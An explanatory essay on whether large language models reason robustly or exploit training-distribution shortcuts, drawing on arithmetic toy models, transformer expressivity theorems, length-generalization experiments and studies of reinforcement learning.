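# Do large models reason robustly, or only perform well on their training distribution?

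## What the question means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. Different models cut text differently. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares three fairly small models, of which Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B take the number 147 as three tokens, one per digit, and Llama-3-8B takes it as one. Training begins with next-token prediction. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. After very many of these adjustments, the model can write text by picking one token, adding it to the input,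 and picking again.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. A model that must answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation before its first token, but if it writes steps first, it can use each one as input to the next. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. During this training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the kinds of output that ended in a right answer become more likely.

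In 2026, large models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but they still get some questions wrong that most people find easy. This is why people disagree about how the models reach their right answers. A model may have a method that works for all problems of a kind, or it may have something narrower that works well enough on problems similar to the ones it learned from.

A model's training distribution is the mix of examples it learned from, including how often each kind appeared. Frequency matters because a model may have been trained on millions of two-digit sums but hardly any 40-digit sums. A distribution shift is a difference between the test problems and the training problems, such as longer numbers or unusual wording.

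Testing a model on data like its training data may not show which rule it has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions rather than what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no number of further pictures from the same source could have shown whether the network was using position or shape.

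The position rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives right answers on most training examples but is wrong for the task in general. Robust reasoning means using a method whose success depends on the structure of a problem and not on how familiar its wording, numbers or length are. The method doesn't have to be the one a person would use, and it can make errors. A noisy procedure is a method that is right for the task in general but sometimes goes wrong in execution, as when a tired person does long multiplication. Shortcuts and noisy procedures both produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, which makes them hard to tell apart.

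### Competence and performance

Linguists faced the same problem with people. Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in practice. Ordinary speech is full of false starts and broken rules, but these don't show that the speaker lacks the grammar. Both the linguist and a child learning to talk have to infer the rules from this imperfect speech.

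*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to neural networks. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin doesn't know the language. Psychologists separate the two kinds of failure by removing a suspected obstacle and testing again. Infants drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support than at one in which it rests on a surface, so the obstacle was probably motor control. The same method gave the opposite result with chimpanzees. They might have failed to learn English only because their vocal tracts can't produce it, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases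 but never the syntax.

Based on cases like these, Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines fairly. An experimenter can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or fit the task to each. For instance, image classifiers confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which is less strange given that they must pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same forced choice, people agreed with the machines more often than expected by chance. Some differences remain even when people and machines have the same options. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance, although people find this two-choice task trivial.

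In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate the distinction between performance and competence for language models without the word "knowledge", which many would hesitate to apply to a machine. Performance is how closely a model's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They object that researchers apply the distinction only to good scores, which they suspect a model of getting through a trick, while accepting bad scores as evidence that it lacks competence.

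Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can produce a bad score in a model with the relevant capacity:

- The test may demand something extra. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and also simply compared the probabilities the models gave to each. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) even proposes that, if language models have a competence at all, the natural place to look for it is in those probabilities, with prompted answers counting as performance.
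- The model may have too little room to compute. The same model can fail a problem when it must answer directly and solve it when it may write a longer chain of thought.
- Another process may interfere. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network had already formed a general method while leftover memorised answers were still dragging down its score on unseen sums.

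*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction does not apply to current models as it does to people. People get lost in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, and the usual explanation is limited working memory. According to the paper, there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how a language model handles these sentences. That may be right about grammar, but it is harder to maintain about reasoning, where Millière and Rathkopf can point to direct evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues raised a model's scores on difficult mathematics and science questions just by letting it write more before answering. Geiping and colleagues got a similar gain from a network that repeats an internal computation without writing anything down.

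Researchers still disagree about what to assume when a result could reflect either an ability or a shortcut. Adapting Morgan's canon, an old rule of animal psychology, Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result. Millière and Rathkopf think that countering one bias with another won't make anyone impartial. The choice of default matters only while the evidence fits both explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a minimal claim that both sides could probably accept, which is that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has a capacity. Settling that requires a test on which the rival explanations predict different results.

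### Three learners

Suppose three learners add pairs of whole numbers in which every digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9.

The memoriser has stored the answer to every sum of two three-digit numbers. There are a million such sums, counting numbers like 007 as three-digit, and the memoriser has no stored answers for longer numbers.

The neighbour-checker works out the carry into each column using only the two digits in the column to its right. If those digits add up to 10 or more, it carries 1; otherwise it carries nothing. It gets 147 + 293 right because 4 + 9 is 13, so a 1 goes into the hundreds and the answer is 440. But it gets 147 + 255 wrong. The middle digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so it carries nothing into the hundreds and gives 302. The right answer is 402, because the 12 in the units column sends a 1 into the middle column, which turns the 9 into a 10 and carries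 a 1 into the hundreds.

The careless adder knows long addition, and writes a wrong digit in 3% of columns, at random.

| Share of sums fully right | 3 digits | 20 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Neighbour-checker | about 91% | about 40% | under 1% |
| Careless adder | about 91% | about 54% | about 5% |

The careless adder's figures are 0.97 raised to the power of the number of columns. Of the hundred possible pairs of digits, 45 make 10 or more and ten make exactly 9. The neighbour-checker fails whenever a column that makes 10 or more is immediately to the right of one that makes 9, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045 for any two neighbouring columns. A three-digit sum has two pairs of neighbouring columns, and the failure can't occur in both at once (the middle column would have to make both 9 and 10 or more), so the score is 1 − 0.09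 = 91%. For longer numbers, if *a*(*n*) is the chance of getting an *n*-digit sum right, then *a*(*n*) = *a*(*n* − 1) − 0.045 × *a*(*n* − 2), starting from *a*(0) = *a*(1) = 1.

The memoriser gets the best score on three-digit sums, but it can't add in any useful sense. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* relates this problem to Wittgenstein's observation that finitely many examples never fix a rule. For example, a child who continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111 may be correctly listing the solutions of some equation. Kripke raised the same problem about addition, since everyone has only ever done finitely many sums. Schools still use exams to judge whether children have learned a rule, but the essay gives reasons to doubt that exam scores are strong evidence that a language model has learned one. In one test it cites, the reasoning model o1-mini multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly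 but got 69.2% of products right when one number had six digits and the other eight. A nine-year-old who multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly would pass without being tested on longer ones. Teachers also ask children to show their work. A chain of thought looks like the equivalent, but it is more output from the same model and may not reflect what produced the answer.

Testing on longer sums quickly identifies the memoriser but hardly separates the careless adder from the neighbour-checker. Both start at 91% accuracy and fall towards zero as the sums get longer, and the gap between them depends entirely on the 3% error rate per digit chosen for the careless adder. With an error rate of 4.7%, the careless adder would get 38% of 20-digit sums right and under 1% of 100-digit sums, almost the same as the neighbour-checker. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers doesn't help much either,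 because the neighbour-checker gets about 5% of its digits wrong in long sums, which looks like ordinary carelessness.

Choosing the problems distinguishes the two much better. On 100-digit sums in which no column adds to 9, the neighbour-checker gets every answer right, while the careless adder still gets 5%. On three-digit sums like 147 + 255, where a carry has to pass through a column that adds to 9, the neighbour-checker gets none right, while the careless adder still gets 91%.

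Running each adder several times also tells them apart. The neighbour-checker gives 302 for 147 + 255 every time, so a majority vote changes nothing. The careless adder's mistakes land in different columns on different runs, so a vote removes most of them. With five independent runs and a vote on each digit, a wrong digit survives only if at least three runs go wrong in the same column. That happens in about 0.03% of columns, and accuracy on 100-digit sums rises from 5% to about 97%.

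Baeumel and colleagues argue that two real models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, add in a similar way to the neighbour-checker. They say the models, which write an answer from left to right and so must produce the first digit before working out the rest, check only the next column for a carry and guess when that column sums to 9. The researchers calculated that this rule should get the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and not far from Mistral's 94.6%. The match is less exact than it looks, because the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a column sums to 9 a tenth of the time, which lowers the prediction to 95%.

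The types of sums the models got wrong are better evidence. Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The two models had trouble with the first digit in two of the sets. In one, a carry passes through a middle column that adds up to 9. In the other, the middle column adds up to 9 but no carry reaches it. The strict neighbour-checking rule would get the second set entirely right, so a rule that guesses when the middle column adds up to 9 fits the models better.

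### Telling a shortcut from a noisy procedure

The example yields four differences that an experimenter can observe without looking inside the learner:

- A shortcut's failures share some feature of the problem, and problems without that feature come out right even when they are long. A noisy procedure can fail anywhere, and fails more often the more steps there are.
- Given the same problem again, a shortcut tends to fail again. A noisy procedure usually gets it right on another try, provided the problem isn't so long that nearly every run contains a mistake somewhere.
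- A majority vote over several runs repairs a noisy procedure and leaves a shortcut where it was.
- Someone who knows the shortcut can write down its wrong answers in advance, as with 302. Random mistakes allow no such prediction.

Each of these can mislead. A shortcut that guesses, as Mistral and Gemma seem to, gives different answers on different runs, which looks like noise if the problem is tried only once. The sign of such a shortcut is a problem that keeps splitting the runs about evenly, however many there are, while similar problems never fail. Conversely, a repeated mistake may reflect the model's settings. Developers and experimenters can lower the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of tokens. Baeumel and colleagues kept it at 0.1 to get consistent answers. A model run that way will repeat a mistake because little randomness is left, whatever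 method it uses, so it makes more sense to vary the problem in harmless ways than to ask it again.

Clusters of errors also need a baseline. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that when small networks got 20-digit sums wrong, almost all the failures involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. But more than 98% of randomly chosen 20-digit sums fit that description, so a meaningful test compares failure rates on sums with and without those carries. Even a higher failure rate on sums with those carries wouldn't by itself show that a network used a shortcut, because carrying is an extra step at which a noisy procedure can also go wrong.

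### Robust to what, and by how much

The line between the wrong kind of method (the neighbour-checker) and the right kind (the careless adder) is blurrier than these examples suggest. A neighbour-checker that looks two columns to the right instead of one fails only when a carry must pass through two consecutive columns that make 9. It gets 99.6% of three-digit sums right, 92% of 20-digit sums and 64% of 100-digit sums, far better than the careless adder at every length. It is still a shortcut, but each further column it looks at brings it closer to full long addition, and for numbers of any fixed length it eventually becomes equivalent to it.

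Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies what should stay stable, what is changing, over what range it changes, and how much loss is tolerable. The memoriser's accuracy is fully robust to changing the digits in three-digit sums but not at all robust to adding a fourth digit. The neighbour-checker's accuracy is robust to any increase in length as long as no column adds up to 9. The careless adder's accuracy is robust to changes in digits but not in length, unless a fall from 91% to 5% is tolerable.

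The careless adder can still count as a robust reasoner, even though its score depends heavily on length. A 100-digit sum is less familiar than a three-digit one, but it also has more columns in which to make a mistake, and only dependence on familiarity counts against robust reasoning. The fair score to expect on a longer problem is therefore the one that the same error rate per step would give, which is about 5% for 100 columns at 3%. A learner that scores 5% there may be adding each column as accurately as it did on three-digit sums.

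## What theory says transformers can compute and learn

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. It helps to know whether a transformer could do long addition at all before asking whether a particular model adds like the neighbour-checker or the careless adder. Mathematicians can answer part of the first question without testing any model. Their results concern three claims that are easy to confuse: that some setting of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) solves a task, that training would find such a setting, and that the trained network would then run without mistakes.

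### Answering at once

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from earlier positions, a step called attention, and then does a small calculation. All positions do this at the same time, which makes transformers quick to train, but a position can use another position's result only in a later layer. A 32-layer network can therefore do only about 32 rounds of work in sequence before its first output token, however long the input is.

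Complexity theorists study this kind of shallow, parallel computation using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that operate on 0s and 1s. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when the longest path from input to output stays the same length however long the input is, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A gate in these circuits can check whether at least *k* of its inputs are 1.

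*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that for an input of *n* tokens, the network stores each intermediate value in a number of bits proportional to log *n*, about enough to write down a position in the input. More precision doesn't help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proved the same bound for far more bits than anyone could use in practice. With only a fixed number of bits, the network is limited to a smaller class of problems, solvable by circuits whose gates can't count, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved. For long enough strings of 0s and 1s, such a network can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

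Probably no TC⁰ circuit can work out where five cups in a row end up after a long series of rearrangements. This was still a conjecture in April 2026, though a widely believed one. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the task, the ones that answered immediately mostly scored about 20%, which is what guessing among five cups would give.

The bound applies to inputs of unlimited length, so it may not matter at the lengths people use. A transformer can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, so each round halves the number left. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates that 32 layers are enough for any task of this type on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for strings of up to about 440,000. Each doubling of the length therefore takes about four more layers.

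Addition is easier than tracking cups. Whether a column receives a carry depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9. If those digits add up to 10 or more, the column receives a carry; otherwise it doesn't. This rule can be applied to every column at once, so the number of rounds doesn't grow with the length of the numbers. Addition is in TC⁰, and a transformer can in principle add correctly without writing any steps.

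### Writing steps first

The bound doesn't cover a model that writes a chain of thought. Each new token starts again at the bottom layer, so the number of layers limits the work per token but not the total. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a fixed-depth transformer gains from this on an input of *n* tokens:

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
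|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory (about log *n* bits) |
| Proportional to *n* | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of internal states, such as tracking the cups, and some harder ones |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of *n* |

The precision is again logarithmic, now in the combined length of the input and the written steps. The positive results also require some departures from standard networks, including attention that splits its weight evenly among the best-matching positions and gives none to the rest.

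Li and colleagues showed that a transformer with a fixed number of bits of precision can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, one for each gate. At each step, attention retrieves the gate's inputs, and the network computes the gate's value and writes it as the next token. The position encodings store the circuit's wiring, so the construction may need a different network for every input length.

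In the cup experiments, networks that wrote down the arrangement after each move solved the task. Li and colleagues also trained networks to output the same partial results without reading them back. These networks failed, so the extra training information in the partial results was not enough on its own.

Whether a single transformer with unlimited steps is Turing complete, meaning it can compute everything a computer can, depends on seemingly minor details. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and bits is Turing complete if its context window, the stretch of text it can attend to, is long enough. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a fixed transformer with finite precision can't even do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length,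 however many steps it writes.

These theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Li and Wang recalculate the position codes whenever the window grows, and they assume an idealised form of attention that always picks the best match. Qiao and colleagues hold everything fixed, so as inputs get longer, the position codes repeat and small attention weights round to zero, and the network eventually cannot distinguish some very long inputs. They also prove that an agent, which they define as a system that combines transformers with external memory and simple tools, does not have this limit.

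### What training finds

Training can fail to find weights that solve a task even when such weights exist. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict when training will succeed. It started from RASP, a programming language whose basic operations match what a transformer's layers do. RASP has no loops, because a network with a fixed number of layers can't repeat a step as often as a long input requires. The paper's version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that seemed hard to learn, especially arithmetic on positions. A RASP-L program can check which of two positions comes first or move along by one, but it can't calculate where the middle of the input is.

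"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer trained on short examples will probably handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training examples varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

In the usual format for addition, lining up the digits of two numbers takes arithmetic on positions, and the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry from the last digits. Zhou and colleagues removed both problems by putting matching letters in front of the digits and writing the answer backwards, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7 and the answer became b1a9. A short program can solve this version, and most of their networks learned to add numbers somewhat longer than any in training.

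The condition about varied data explains how a shortcut could survive training. On random sums, a model that works out each carry by checking only a few columns to the right is nearly always right, so there are few errors for training to correct.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. This learner sees every input up to a certain length and picks a transformer that is about as simple as possible while fitting them all perfectly. If a program in a language similar to RASP-L can solve the task, and the training inputs are long enough, the learner is also correct on every input up to twice the training length.

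Plain addition has no such guarantee. The networks that the theorem covers can carry only a number of bits proportional to log *n* from the first half of an input to the second, but adding two numbers requires every digit of the first one. In the experiments, the theory predicted on which tasks transformers would generalize to longer inputs, even though all of the tasks were in TC⁰. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), the same theory explains transformers' persistent glitches on FlipFlop, a simple memory task.

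The theorem applies to an ideal learner, though, while real training makes small adjustments to random starting weights using a sample of the data. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether the result carries over to real training. A large network starts out with many computations chaotically mixed, so a short program may exist without being easy to learn. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a network will fail at any particular length. Results can also depend on the network's design. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extends the approach to addition by running the same layers repeatedly, with more repeats for harder problems.

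Writing out steps increases a transformer's expressive power but doesn't remove the difficulty of learning, at least with a fixed vocabulary and the usual position codes. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, under those conditions, the tasks with guaranteed generalization to longer sequences all stay inside TC⁰, even when the network writes a chain of thought. A transformer can track the cups by writing steps, but no theorem of this kind guarantees that it will learn to do so for longer sequences than it was trained on.

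The format of the steps matters. Kraus and colleagues recovered the full power of a computer, while keeping the guarantee, by giving every position its own label and recording each change to a value in the chain instead of the value itself. This requires a vocabulary that grows with the problem. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) had obtained a similar result using position codes. Kraus and colleagues point out that nobody had yet trained a language model with those codes.

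### How errors add up

A network that has learned the right method can still make mistakes. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that such mistakes make long outputs very likely to fail when a model writes one token at a time. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) calls this the LeCun model. With one error per thousand steps, the chance of success is 37% over 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 steps.

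This is the careless adder's formula, with *p* = 0.03 and one step per column. So even if LeCun's formula were exactly right, it would describe a noisy procedure and wouldn't be evidence of a shortcut. It also depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail.

Errors may not be independent. At an average error rate of 1% per step, the formula gives a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. If half the problems are free of errors and the other half have an error rate of 2%, the average is the same but the success rate is 57%, because more of the errors fall in runs that have already failed. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that the formula, which assumes independent errors, fits reasoning models poorly on long repetitive tasks. They think the errors are correlated because the same slightly wrong attention weights act at every step. In their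 model the errors also grow with the length of the task, so a constant *p* is doubtful too. Bie and colleagues, however, found that one common type of carrying mistake looked largely independent.

A wrong intermediate step may not affect the final answer, and many steps carry almost no risk of error. In Bie and colleagues' version of the formula, *n* counts only the close carries, which are columns that add up to 9 or 10, including any incoming carry, and so fall just below or at the threshold for carrying. A random 100-digit sum has about 19. At an error rate of 1%, counting these instead of all 100 columns raises the predicted success rate from 37% to 83%.

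The formula also assumes that the model never corrects its errors. If a model corrects nine out of ten, a per-step error rate of 1% drops to 0.1%. That raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%, but over 1,000 steps it falls to 37% again, so correcting a fixed share of errors delays the decline without preventing it.

Repeating each step and taking a majority vote does much better. Five independent attempts per step reduce a 1% error rate to about 0.001%, which gives 99% success over 1,000 steps. Nine attempts per step give about 99% success over a million steps. The number of attempts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But this works only if the attempts fail independently, and the neighbour-checker's attempts don't.

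### What theorems can settle

For some tasks, a theorem can rule out robust reasoning. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is right, any fixed-depth transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal describe that answers without writing out intermediate steps will fail to track the cups on some long enough sequences. Even if it scores perfectly on short sequences, it isn't using a method that works at every length.

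We can't draw that conclusion about addition, because a transformer can implement a correct method. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B seem to check only one column ahead for a carry. The architecture doesn't require this limit, so it must come from what they learned.

Theorems about expressive power can't show whether a network has learned to add correctly or only to check one column, because the two networks can have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. Results on learning come closer to showing this, but they describe an ideal learner with complete data, while real models learn from a mixture of text that outsiders mostly can't inspect. To know what a model learned from, researchers can train small networks on data they choose.

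## Small models trained on known data

Researchers who generate all of a network's training data can leave out one combination of operations, or every sum longer than 20 digits, and test the network on what they left out. They can also work out which wrong rules would fit the training examples.

### Matching fragments of solutions

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an influential argument that transformers don't learn general methods for problems with many steps. They tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and a dynamic-programming problem that involves picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible total without picking any two neighbours. GPT-4, then the strongest public model, got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on many small problems.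 It did very well on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included the worked steps.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match parts of a solution to parts they saw in training, rather than working through the problem systematically. As evidence, they found that the calculations behind right answers had appeared in the training examples more often than those behind wrong answers.

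This evidence fits their explanation, but also others. A procedure that makes occasional random errors would also fail more often on larger problems, and a model may make fewer mistakes in calculations it has practised more. The researchers also knew only the fine-tuning data, not GPT-3's earlier training text. Later models such as o1-mini can solve larger problems, but they still have a limit.

### DataAlchemy

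Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, so all the training data was known. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, uses short strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A typical problem gives a string and two operation labels, and the network must write the string after the first operation and then the final answer. For APPL with F1 and then F2, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

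The researchers varied which pairs of operations the networks saw in training:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Whole solution right |
|---|---|---|
| The same as in the test | Any of these | 100% |
| Three of the four possible pairs | The fourth | 0.01% |
| F1, F1 | F1, F2 | 0% |
| F1, F1 | F2, F2 | 0% |

The two zeros are weak evidence against the networks. The label F2 never appeared in their training, so they could not have learned what it meant, and a person given the same examples would also fail.

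The 0.01% is more informative, because these networks had seen both operations in both positions. But they could still fit their training data perfectly with a shortcut. If the missing pair is F2, F2, every training problem that starts with F2 continues with F1, so a network can ignore the second label and apply F1 whenever the first label is F2. This rule would get the first step right and the second wrong, which matches the results, where the networks got every intermediate string right but almost every answer wrong.

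The rule also predicts the few right answers. Zhao and colleagues traced these to strings such as ANAN, for which the two operations give the same result. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 (0.006%) have this property at the second step. The rule fits less well in another experiment, which replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string. The networks solved 7% or 9% of problems with the missing pair, depending on the pair, while coincidence alone would give about 4%.

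Networks trained only on F1 followed by F2 were then tested on the reverse order. They got every intermediate string wrong because they still applied F1 first. Their final answers were all correct because these two operations produce the same string in either order. This matters when using chains of thought as evidence of method, because a model can reach a right answer through steps the problem didn't ask for.

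Networks trained only on four-letter strings also failed completely at other lengths, solving no problems with two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one network wrote a four-letter answer. Again, a rule such as "the answer has four letters" fitted all the training data. Performance also depended on the number of steps in the training problems. When the researchers increased the share of one-step problems without changing the total amount of data, the networks got better at one-step problems and worse at two-step problems.

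Zhao and colleagues tested changes of format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens, and insertions did the most damage. It's hard to say how much of the drop is a failure of reasoning, because some of the changes alter the problem. If a meaningless token replaces one of the letters, the string no longer has an obvious right answer.

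A little fine-tuning repaired the failures on new pairs of operations. The networks quickly learned a missing pair even when it made up only about 15 in every 100,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. The networks may instead have already had most of what they needed, so that a few examples were enough to rule out the shortcut. But for unfamiliar strings, fine-tuning helped only if the new examples closely resembled the test strings.

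Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a sophisticated form of structured pattern matching" constrained by the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that puts an upper limit on a model's test error. The limit rises with the distance between the training and test distributions, but an upper limit can't show that a model must fail. When none of the test problems appeared in training, the distance is at its maximum and the limit is higher than the largest possible error, so even a model that makes no errors would satisfy the theorem.

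### From small models to large ones

Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, objected to these conclusions in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, partly because he considered a network with about 600,000 parameters too small to support any claims about reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues' published results answer much of this objection. They trained networks with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and the larger ones failed in the same way. They also fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems. On the missing pair, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems and almost 0% on three-step ones.

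These larger models had learned from very varied text, but the fine-tuning was narrow and long, at 24,000 steps of 128 examples each. Every example that taught them what the labels meant also fitted the shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that narrow training produces narrow behaviour even in a fairly large model, but it can't show that a model will behave narrowly on tasks it learned from varied data. For arithmetic or algebra, a large model's training data is far more varied than three pairs of operations.

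Goedecke makes two other objections. The first is that the letter problems require following a fixed recipe, whereas reasoning models also choose between approaches and abandon those that don't work. The second is that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner and never tests people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field. The second objection is fair as a criticism of the word "mirage". The first is weaker, because a model that can't reliably apply two known operations in a new order will have trouble with harder reasoning too.

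### Longer sums

Addition gives the clearest evidence that small networks can go well beyond their training data. *Position as Probability* (2025) collects several results on sums longer than any in training. Networks that McLeish and colleagues trained on sums of up to 20 digits got 97.9% of 100-digit sums right, which corresponds to about one wrong column in 5,000. The neighbour-checker would get under 1% of such sums right.

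The main change was to the position codes, which give a transformer the location of each token. Ordinary codes count from the start of the text or measure the distance between tokens, so longer sums contain positions and distances that were not in the training data. McLeish and colleagues used Abacus embeddings, which encode each digit's place within its own number. Digits that belong in the same column get the same code, so the network doesn't have to learn to align them.

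In another experiment in *Position as Probability*, networks trained on sums of up to 40 digits got 99% of 100-digit sums right. They used labels that mark matching digits and a learned code for distance called FIRE. On the same task with the same labels, accuracy fell to 0% when FIRE was replaced with RoPE, a position code that many large language models use. A failure on longer sums may therefore be due more to how a network represents position than to an inability to learn to carry.

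The order of the digits matters too. In many of these experiments, including Zhou and colleagues' work on RASP-L, the network writes the answer backwards, which makes a rule much like the neighbour-checker's correct. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so they don't determine on their own whether a carry reaches the hundreds. But if the network has already written the middle digit of the answer, it can use that digit too. The digit is 0, which is possible only if a carry came in from the units and went on to the hundreds. The network then only needs to check one column to the right, however long the sum is.

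Data from related tasks can also help. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained small transformers on addition together with tasks such as marking which columns produce a carry. When the related task included longer examples, the networks could also handle sums longer than any they had trained on.

These successes are less dependable than the best scores suggest. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, which reported the 99% result, found that results varied widely with the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Reporting practices can hide this variation. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trains each design five times and reports the longest inputs that any of the five networks could handle. This is a sensible way to find out what a design can learn, but it doesn't measure how often training succeeds.

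### Reinforcement learning and new combinations

Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which none of the experiments above included. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models anything new. Much of the argument is about pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on one or a few attempts, but that the original model caught up over many more attempts. This suggests that the original model could already produce the right solutions and that reinforcement learning only made them more frequent.

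Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with skills that could not have been in the model's earlier training data. They wrote 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. For instance, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does on its own. The definitions were visible only while the model generated practice solutions, so afterwards it had to apply the functions from memory.

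The researchers then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model further on functions from one group, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. They compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates many solutions and learns to imitate the ones that reached a right answer.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
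|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Only reinforcement learning on pairs of functions produced much ability to combine functions, and it also worked for combinations longer than any in that training. On problems with five functions, the lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. If training had only made solutions the original model could already find more frequent, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts.

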